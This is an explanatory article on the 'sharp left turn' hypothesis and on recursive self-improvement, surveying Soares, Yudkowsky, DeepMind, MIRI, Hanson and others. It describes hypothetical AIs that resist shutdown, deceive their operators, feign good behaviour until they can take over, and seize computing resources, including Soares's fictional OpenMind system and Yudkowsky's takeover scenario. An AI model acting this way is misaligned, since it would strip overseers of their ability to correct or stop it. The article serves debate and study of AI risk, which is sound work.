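# The sharp left turn: recursive self-improvement, general intelligence and whether alignment keeps up

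## Terms and origin of the idea

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how an artificial intelligence could become dangerous after a long period of good behaviour. It holds that an AI's abilities will eventually extend far beyond anything its developers trained it for, while the properties that made it safe will not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, named the hypothesis in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He had in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often take him to mean recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI's gains in ability lead to further gains in itself or its successors. He says in a footnote that he does not, and he regards self-improvement as only one way to reach that kind of intelligence.

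Soares illustrates the idea with an imagined company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds. Simple training makes a system pursue whatever objective the staff describe in English. The staff also train it to let certain "operator" characters remove it from a game, to leave the landscape in Minecraft unmined, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The system passes every test. Then it becomes able to act in physics, bioengineering and psychology, where nobody has tested it. In Soares's story, its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely carries over to these fields, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and it starts to deceive the operators when that is useful.

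OpenMind is fictional, and we can't draw conclusions about real systems from its story. Defining the hypothesis precisely requires a few terms, which people who argue about it sometimes confuse.

### Capability, alignment and generalization

Capability means what a system can accomplish when it tries, whatever its goal. Alignment means the degree to which the system pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. A locksmith's skill with locks is a capability, while whether he opens only the doors his customers own is a matter of alignment. Greater skill could make him more useful or more dangerous, and a customer can't find out which by testing his skill. The part of alignment that concerns accepting correction, change or shutdown is called corrigibility.

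Knowing right from wrong counts as a capability on these definitions, because someone can know what is right without acting on it, as a swindler who passes an ethics exam does. Soares applies the point to language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. He thinks GPT's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

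Generalization means keeping a trained ability or disposition in situations unlike those met in training. In statistics, a distribution describes which cases occur and how often, and a distribution shift is a change in that distribution. Someone who learned to swim in a pool faces a distribution shift when she enters the sea, with its waves, cold and current. Her skill generalizes if she can still stay afloat there. Developers can rarely avoid such shifts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists some that a robot faces outside the laboratory, including interference from people, materials its limbs cannot handle, and wear and tear.

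The shift that matters most for the sharp left turn comes from the system's own growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes operating at a highly intelligent level as a drastic shift from operating at a lower one, because new options open up. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, calls this a self-generated distribution shift. His examples are video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control, which humans invented and so added to their own choices. Similarly, when a teenager passes her driving test, her town stays the same, but the family rules about the bicycle no longer cover what she can do.

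*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two ways a system can fail under a distribution shift. The system may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The usual illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward to reach a coin. In the version that *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes, the coin sits at the far right during training and at a random place during testing. The agent reaches the coin consistently in training but ignores it completely in testing. It had apparently learned to run to the right, which was enough to reach the coin during training.

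*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only to systems that, in the new setting, still have the capabilities the intended goal would require. A CoinRun agent that could no longer jump over obstacles would be broken, so the term would not apply to it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger with two probabilities. They concern a true goal, which the developers want, and a proxy goal, which an agent might learn instead. The paper calls a game level distinguishing if the two goals call for different behavior there. α is the probability that a training level is distinguishing, and β is the probability that a deployment level is, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The paper focuses mainly on the case where α is very close to zero and β is very close to one. Training then almost never penalizes the proxy, even though the two goals call for different behavior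 on almost every level in deployment. In the CoinRun version above, α is zero because the coin is always at the far right in training, and β is high because a randomly placed coin is seldom there.

It matters whether a system failed through incompetence or because it had the wrong goal, since making it more competent can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using two models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what earns reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

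Outside toy examples, goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a failure of capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal may often bring a failure of capability with it, and it judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time. In CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over only to another arrangement of the same game, whereas the sharp left turn concerns skill that carries over to whole fields of activity. The usual name for that breadth is general intelligence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* explains the phrase as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although evolution never selected them for it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with the same breadth.

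### Outer and inner optimizers

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from what the developers wanted, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The system's behaviour comes from repeating these adjustments over an enormous number of examples, rather than from rules written by hand.

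Gradient descent is an optimizer in the sense used in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. Most things an optimizer produces are not optimizers themselves. The paper gives the example of an image classifier, which training has tuned for low error but which generally does no searching. A trained network could nevertheless run a search of its own, comparing possible actions by some objective. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer; plainer names are outer and inner optimizer. The paper warns that safety properties of the outer optimizer may not transfer to the inner one.

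*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent can misgeneralize its goal without containing an inner optimizer. The CoinRun agent, for example, may have had only a habit of running right.

The standard example of the pair is evolution and the human brain. Natural selection is the outer optimizer. Over many generations, genes that help their carriers leave descendants become more common. The brain is an inner optimizer. It compares two routes home, or two ways of wording a request, and chooses between them in seconds, without any change to the person's genes. It chooses by standards such as hunger, comfort and affection. Those standards spread because they tended to result in surviving offspring, though few people think about offspring when they eat.

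Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for what selection favours, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. People easily mistake it for the number of children someone has. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. By this measure, a childless aunt whose help lets four more nieces and nephews survive has done as well as if she had raised two children. Yudkowsky and Soares treat fitness as what evolution optimized humans for. Kaj Sotala disagreed in the title of a 2023 post that Byrnes lists, calling fitness a measure of the strength of selection rather than its target.

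Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. How long it lasts is separate from how smoothly it runs, so a fast takeoff can be smooth and a slow one can happen in steps. Yudkowsky also uses the word for our own species, writing of a Cro-Magnon takeoff that lasted about 50,000 years.

A takeoff forecast is only about AI capabilities, while the sharp left turn adds a claim about alignment. Someone can accept the forecast and reject the claim about alignment. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) thinks a fast takeoff could happen, for instance through AI systems contributing to AI research, but expects alignment techniques would mostly keep working.

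### Where the phrase came from

Both founding texts appeared in the first half of June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In the earlier one, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave 43 reasons why AGI is likely to be lethal. One is that developers cannot make a system safe by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so any alignment they achieve in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Point 21 ends with a sentence that later writers repeatedly returned to: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Point 22 ends with nearly the same words.

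Soares devoted a separate post to that one claim. He introduces the phrase "sharp left turn" when summarizing his argument, as a label for the moment when systems begin to work really well in domains far beyond their training. He does not explain the image, and his argument does not depend on the direction of the turn.

EA Crux Project's *Sharp Left Turn* dates Soares's post to July 2022. The correct date is 15 June 2022, as listed in the LessWrong archive on GreaterWrong, a site that presents the forum's posts in another format. The July date may have come from MIRI's *July 2022 newsletter* (Bensinger, 2022), which summarized the two posts one after the other at the end of that month.

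Yudkowsky called his list "a poorly organized list of individual rants", and Soares, who had cut his post out of a longer draft with Rob Bensinger's help, said he was not terribly happy with it. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022), published on 12 August 2022 by four researchers associated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, restated the hypothesis as a set of separate claims, with possible mechanisms for some of them. In April 2023 Pope denied that human evolution gives any support to the idea. When his essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2023) and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (Jan Kulveit, 2023) disputed his case.

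## What the sharp left turn argument claims

Soares wrote his argument as loose prose, and at its centre Soares says he is summarizing his view instead of arguing for it. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It will be able to threaten the whole world more or less on its own, and nobody will have had to train it for its most skilled feats.
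2. Many kinds of training teach the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, which can serve almost any goal.
3. Nothing pulls the system's goals towards its developers' goals with similar strength.
4. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if nobody shuts it down or restricts it, so greater ability works against the limits its developers trained into it.

The conclusion is that when the system becomes capable in those fields, its alignment will by default not extend to them, and its developers will lose the ability to direct or correct it.

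Soares's "by default" forecast is about what happens if developers rely on methods that have worked only on less capable systems, so showing that alignment is solvable would not refute it. He calls it a misconception that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult. He considers it a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, except that people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general intelligences. He was pessimistic in 2022 because almost nobody seemed to him to be working on the central difficulty.

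The forecast also doesn't depend on human values being complicated. In a follow-up post, Soares imagines developers who want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is only carbon atoms in a known lattice, so the developers need no moral philosophy to say what they want. He thinks they could train a system to build diamond-like things in many training environments, but that after the turn it would do something else.

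A harder test, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability. Getting strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the system, and its stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible.

### OpenMind before and after the turn

The staff of Soares's imaginary company have fair grounds for confidence, since they trained the system to behave well and don't rig their tests. But they run the tests in games and simulations, where the system has few options. When an operator character removes it from a game, it may have no way to copy itself elsewhere or change the operator's mind, so the staff can't tell from the test whether it accepts shutdown or has never had an alternative.

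| What OpenMind trains | What the staff see in tests | What happens after the turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely | It avoids the error | Carries over |
| Pursuing an objective described in English | It is easy to direct | Fails: the staff can no longer direct it |
| Letting operators remove it from a game | It accepts removal | Fails: it tries to avoid shutdown and deceives people when that helps |
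| Leaving the landscape in Minecraft unmined | It has little impact on its surroundings | Fails: the restriction gives way |
| Answering moral dilemmas correctly | It does as well as on other questions | It probably still knows the answers, but they need not guide what it does |

Soares doesn't say what happens to the moral training, so the last entry is an inference from his distinction between knowing what is right and acting on it. The training that carries over makes the system's beliefs more accurate, and accurate beliefs are useful whatever the system is trying to do.

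Soares expects real systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, which he thinks will give people a false sense of security. As an analogy, he says that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect a chimp with an enhanced mind to be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive.

The story illustrates the forecast but isn't evidence for it, because Soares chose what would fail in it. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) credit him with identifying a central problem, but object that he relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution and says little directly about why capabilities would generalize further than alignment.

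### DeepMind's version

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind broke the hypothesis into three claims, with two optional additions to the first.

**Claim 1** is that capabilities will generalize far. An AI system will perform impressively in many domains it wasn't optimized for, without special tuning for each. The argument depends on this because no developer will train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it would have to use skills it learned for other purposes. As worded, the claim could mean only that such a system is possible, but the argument also requires that developers are likely to find and build one.

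**Claim 1a** adds that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time, and **claim 1b** that they will do so in a discrete transition rather than continuously. The argument does not depend on either claim, but both would make the danger greater.

**Claim 2** is that alignment techniques that worked before the transition will fail during it. They suited earlier systems, but the new systems either get their abilities from something new or reach a qualitatively higher level, perhaps just through more of the same training. Developers would then need different kinds of techniques.

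**Claim 3** is that people can't step in to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens. They might miss the transition because it happens too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they might notice it but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time.

The team also proposed ways the growth in ability could happen. An AI might learn partly outside the training process, for instance by writing documents to itself and building on them later. Or it might come across an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and then get a week's worth of thinking from the computation that used to give it a day's worth.

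To explain how the transition could be sudden, the team suggested that many skills might improve steadily while one missing skill holds them all back. Their main candidate for the missing skill is situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of how its training and deployment work. Once a system had that knowledge, it could make plans that used abilities it had already possessed for some time. The team left comparable mechanisms for claim 2, the failure of alignment techniques, to a later post. That is a large omission, because the argument predicts danger only if claim 2 holds.

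Since some of the claims are optional, people can believe in a sharp left turn to different degrees:

| Claim | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capabilities generalize to many new domains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1a. They do so in all domains at once | No | No | Yes |
| 1b. They do so in a discrete transition | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Earlier alignment techniques fail | Only in part: some techniques miss or mishandle problems in more capable systems | Yes: developers need a different kind of technique | Yes: developers need a different kind of technique |
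| 3. People can't intervene successfully | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Krakovna came close to the weak version when she later reviewed her team's post. She still endorsed the breakdown and said that writing it had helped her understand the threat "better (or at all)". But she compared it with a broader "consensus" model that DeepMind researchers had published alongside their literature review. In her reading, that model includes far-reaching capabilities and people's failure to intervene, but not simultaneous or sudden generalization.

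She thought the consensus model probably also needs a weak form of claim 2, since an AI can deceive its developers only if their methods fail to detect it, for instance when tools for inspecting its reasoning miss the deception. In most of the failures she expected, the methods would not be fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. Someone who finds a sudden jump implausible can therefore reject the strong version and still believe that much of the danger is real.

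### Does the turn have to be sharp?

Soares does expect the change to be fast. He writes of capabilities leaping forward and alignment failing "in the same stroke". Readers have taken "sharp left turn" to include a rapid gain in ability, a sudden switch from cooperation to treachery, or both. At least one researcher has used it for a bend in a performance curve where improvement speeds up, a meaning that doesn't involve alignment.

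None of Soares's premises requires a sudden change, though. Suppose that a system learns one new field a month for three years, and that its willingness to accept shutdown becomes a little less reliable with each one. By the end it can act in fields where its developers can't control it, which is the failure Soares describes. But the developers had three years to notice the problem. A gradual turn therefore makes claim 3 harder to defend, because Soares would have to explain why people either missed the early failures or saw them and didn't fix them.

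The size of the capability gap between an AI and its supervisors may matter more than how quickly the gap opens. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky names the likelihood of a sharp left turn as one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. He means a turn that opens a massive gap in capability between AI systems and their supervisors. Such a gap could open slowly if the supervisors' tools and understanding didn't keep up.

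### Goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment

Goal misgeneralization can happen in a system as limited as the CoinRun agent. The sharp left turn is a forecast that a similar failure will happen when a system's abilities spread to many new fields, and that people won't be able to reverse the consequences.

A deceptively aligned system already has a goal its developers don't want, and it behaves well so that they won't change that goal. Kenton and colleagues summarize a comparison by the researcher Evan Hubinger, who likens such a system to a man who doesn't care about the Bible but obeys it to stay out of hell. OpenMind's system, by contrast, need not have been hiding anything before the turn, and starts to deceive its operators only once it can gain by doing so.

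People confuse these ideas partly because they overlap. Kenton and colleagues classify the sharp left turn as goal misgeneralization, though they think it may also involve specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the objective its developers wrote down. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture expects capabilities to rise rapidly and behaviour to diverge far from what people aim for. Leahy nevertheless dislikes the term "sharp left turn", which seems to him to imply deception, according to *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023).

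Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization". In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), he describes two AIs that tell jokes and buy flowers for people during training. The first cares about "making people happy" but has a wrong concept of happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks everyone in cells and fills them with opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behavior in training but no longer do so once it has more options. Soares thinks the term is misleading for both AIs, and more so for the second, which had no concept of happiness to generalize wrongly.

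Steven Byrnes replied that the word "misgeneralize" doesn't have to describe anything the AI does in its mind. Programmers say their software did the wrong thing when it departs from what they meant, and an AI can misgeneralize in the same sense. That seems a reasonable defence of the word. Soares's distinction still matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, because correcting an AI's concept of happiness wouldn't help if the AI isn't pursuing happiness at all.

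### How MIRI restated the argument

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes much the same case without the phrase "sharp left turn". Rob Bensinger is its main author, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The essay is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It repeats the claim that training produces goals that match the developers' wishes only under familiar conditions. It also repeats the comparison with evolution, now using our taste for sweet and fatty food as the example.

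However, the dangerous moment in the 2022 argument came when a system's abilities spread to new fields, whereas in *The Problem* it comes when an AI has a real option to take over. The essay compares testing an AI in a toy environment to giving a political candidate power in a board game while he knows you are watching. You would learn nothing about what he would do with real power. An ASI could easily work out that it should behave well until it has an opportunity to take over, so good behaviour in tests may already be deceptive. OpenMind's system, by contrast, began to deceive people only after the turn.

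Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same line in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they contrast an AI that correctly believes it has a realistic option of killing everyone, which must already be safe, with one that doesn't, which people can safely test. They compare the problem to designing a space probe, which engineers can't fully test in the conditions where it has to work. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but only with robust tools and strong predictive theories, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack.

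This version depends less on a sudden jump in capabilities. An AI that improves smoothly will still go from having no real chance of taking over to having one, if it improves enough. Evidence that AI progress is continuous therefore counts for less against MIRI's 2025 argument than against the strong version of the sharp left turn. But MIRI's argument depends more on whether the AI would take over if it could.

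MIRI's proposed remedy also changed. In 2022 Soares hoped that new researchers would work on the central technical problem, and he wanted a way to keep a system aligned through the turn or to align it afterwards. By 2025 MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards ASI, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. According to the essay, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

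### Can evidence count against it?

If Soares expects good behaviour before the turn, it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they regard as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They have a stake in the dispute, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open it by noting that their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

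Soares had raised the objection himself in 2022. He answered that he was naming in advance some results that wouldn't change his mind, such as a language model's success on moral questions, so that nobody could later accuse him of ignoring them. In his follow-up he added that the close link between capability and alignment in current systems is little reason to expect them to stay linked after the turn.

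He said he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he described those levels only as ones he hoped to recognize when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but too late to be of use. He called it an inconvenient property of his model that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was evidence they had already seen.

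The hypothesis is falsifiable in principle, but Soares gives critics very little to test in advance. When Kenton and colleagues listed its weaknesses, they noted that there was little evidence of sharp left turns in machine learning, where training seemed to bring out capabilities gradually. But they added that Soares's model doesn't predict sharp left turns at this stage.

A comment exchange under Byrnes's review of the debate shows how much people disagree about this. One commenter was optimistic because developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever is missing before building the next, without any dangerously large leap. The reply, which its writer admitted was uncharitable, restated this as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

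Both have a point, as a made-up example shows. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a sharp left turn, spread evenly over four successive levels of capability, and a 20 per cent chance to no turn at all. Good behaviour below the first level should barely change her estimate, because she expects it either way. If AI systems then pass two of the levels without a turn, that rules out 40 of her original 80 percentage points, so her estimate should fall to 40 out of the remaining 60, or about 67 per cent. If they pass all four, it should fall to zero. But she can update this way only if she specified the levels beforehand. Otherwise, she could stay at 80 per cent indefinitely by deciding each time that the systems weren't yet general enough.

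## Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned that certainty.

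A machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slightly better one, which may manage an even smaller improvement. If each gain is much smaller than the last, the machines could go on improving forever and never get far past their starting point. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the key issue was what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis holds, each generation gains as much as the last.

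People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several things, some much weaker than Good's explosion. According to a 2026 note by two researchers for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, everyone agrees that the term means feedback from a model's abilities to improvements in models. Some people apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that no longer needs people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a test between these extremes. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that the successor needs less work for a similar advance or gets further on the same resources. This has to continue from one system to the next. A new chatbot that wrote better poems but was no better at AI research would fail the test.

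### One mind, one laboratory or a whole economy

The loop can run inside a single AI that rewrites its own software. In Yudkowsky's illustrative scenario, an AI improves its own code and buys or steals time on other people's computers. By the time those easy gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery and then faster processors.

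Recursive self-improvement can also happen in a laboratory where AI models write code and run experiments for the next model, without any model having to change itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the process can combine AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. It reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems do most of the work of devising, testing and installing improvements, with limited human direction.

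Finally, the loop can run through an economy of many AIs and people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue or a country's output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. No single system or company has to complete the loop alone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates how much research effort such an economy could gain. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the models were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, so the number of AI researchers that could be run was growing about 25-fold a year. Human research effort was growing by about 4 per cent a year. If AI and human effort each started at one unit, the total would grow from 2 units to about 26 in a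 year. This assumes that the trends last until AI effort matches human effort, and a thirteenfold increase in effort needn't produce a proportional increase in progress.

The form the loop takes matters because it determines who could stop it. A company can decide not to train its next model, but nobody can make that decision for a whole economy. If an AI rewrites itself, people might not have a chance to stop it.

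### Hanson's case that gains would spread

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI, or a small group of AIs, could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's slang for a very rapid takeoff.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying this. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing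 most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He also argued that winners pull further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when the first to seize a resource can easily defend it, and less far ahead when competitors can learn from each other, share standards, or need each other's products. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than the earliest forms of life did mainly because information leaked more easily.

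Yudkowsky accepted the list but added an item he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins any better than human tool teams.

Later in the debate they got closer to the source of their disagreement. Hanson pointed out that chimps couldn't copy the brain improvements of early humans, because useful genes rarely cross between species, whereas people can copy each other's inventions. He asked what barrier would stop AI innovations from spreading. Yudkowsky answered that the important gains would be rewritten "brainware", which a human couldn't install even if AIs traded it among themselves.

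That is a good answer to the Engelbart example, since a better mouse didn't change the brains of Engelbart's team. It is weaker if the competitors are AI companies, because a company that learns how a rival improved its model can use the same method on its own model. Hanson's case therefore seems strongest for the laboratory loop, at least where secrets leak. But leaks take time, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a rapid acceleration even a small difference in technical skill could produce a large gap in capability.

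Gains that spread widely can still come quickly. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson himself predicted that the world economy would double in a month to a year.

### The return on reinvestment, k

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restates the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement each gain produces when an AI uses its abilities to improve AI. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky chose the reactor because it is a simple process with the same kind of feedback, and he doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

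Suppose the first round of AI research produces a gain of 10 units, and each later gain is k times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is 10 + 10k + 10k² + … + 10kⁿ⁻¹.

| k | Gain in the tenth round | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | about 20 | about 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | about 52 | about 260 | about 1,870 |

When k is 0.5, the AI improves itself in every round but never gains more than 20 units in total. Good's machine would then fit his description without causing an explosion. Chalmers's thesis corresponds to k = 1, where progress continues at a steady rate. When k is 1.2, each round adds more than the last.

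The table doesn't show how long a round takes. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons took two minutes to double because a small fraction of them arrived late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by editing its software could finish a round much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

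Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 and life goes on mostly as before. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the economy, with no single AI contributing more than a tiny part of it. He says this is roughly Hanson's view, but that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. To support that possibility, he cites the evolution of the human brain. He also argues that people achieved everything from farming to computers without being able to reinvest the gains in bigger or faster brains, which an AI could do.

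### Why k might fall

k doesn't have to stay the same from one round to the next. If it starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 after each round, the gains rise from 10 to about 13 and then shrink to less than 1 by the tenth round. The total is about 83, less than if k had been 1 throughout. Someone who saw only the first three rounds might think an explosion had begun.

The simplest reason that progress per unit of research effort might fall is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many people have observed that AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. The problem is older than AI, and economists have found that research effort keeps rising across many industries while progress per unit of effort keeps falling. *From Grind to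 Grasp* points out that progress can still speed up if enough people work in parallel and share what they learn.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which stall unless AI starts to speed up the other process too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already run into a version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code that people's ability to review it became the bottleneck.

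Other shortages could have the same effect. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose worthwhile research questions. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train models, so having more ideas may just mean a longer wait to test them. Some better algorithms may give their full benefit only in larger training runs. Training data may run short, and local opposition has already led to data centres being cancelled in the United States.

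The economic loop counteracts some of these limits, so they aren't conclusive. A company that earns more from a better model can buy more chips and data, which might raise k again.

### Improvement without a fixed goal

The table above measures the AI's ability, not its goals. Two laboratories could have identical capability curves even if each model in one passed its developers' goals on to its successor, while in the other the goals drifted a little with each successor. If each successor in the second laboratory independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the right goals, the chance of ten in a row keeping them would be about 60 per cent. These numbers are made up, but knowing k wouldn't help anyone judge whether 95 per cent is too high or too low.

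Yudkowsky writes in a footnote that an AI's rapid rise to great power is not necessarily good or bad, because the result depends on the AI's goals. In 2008, Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than all others and still treat people well, and Hanson changed his wording.

A fast loop also doesn't guarantee the broad abilities that the sharp left turn requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow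 system might discover a way of learning that works in every field.

Recursive self-improvement could supply the far-reaching capabilities in Soares's argument, but his claim that alignment won't follow needs separate support, so Pope can accept fast gains and still reject that claim. Recursive self-improvement does make the DeepMind team's third claim, that people can't intervene, easier to defend, because rapid gains leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that how people secure, monitor and shape AI systems matters much more if those systems can build their own successors.

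### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

Most accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that if people should be afraid to create something more capable than themselves whose goals they can't guarantee, so should an AI. By "afraid" he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it were afraid.

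In his main example, developers train AI1 to make paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal into the right shape. AI1 then trains a more capable system, AI2, with the same reward formula. AI2 discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to care about casting. Casting makes more paper clips, but AI1 would regard it as a waste of good metal. AI2 might even destroy AI1 to stop it from interfering.

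AI1 can copy its reward formula, but it can't copy only its goals into a new mind, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. The new mind could therefore end up with different goals, and so could AI1 if it retrained itself. AI1 could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is for AI1 itself to bend as much metal as possible, each copy would have the goal of doing the bending itself and would be a rival. Salib considers faster hardware a safer choice for AI1, although it might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

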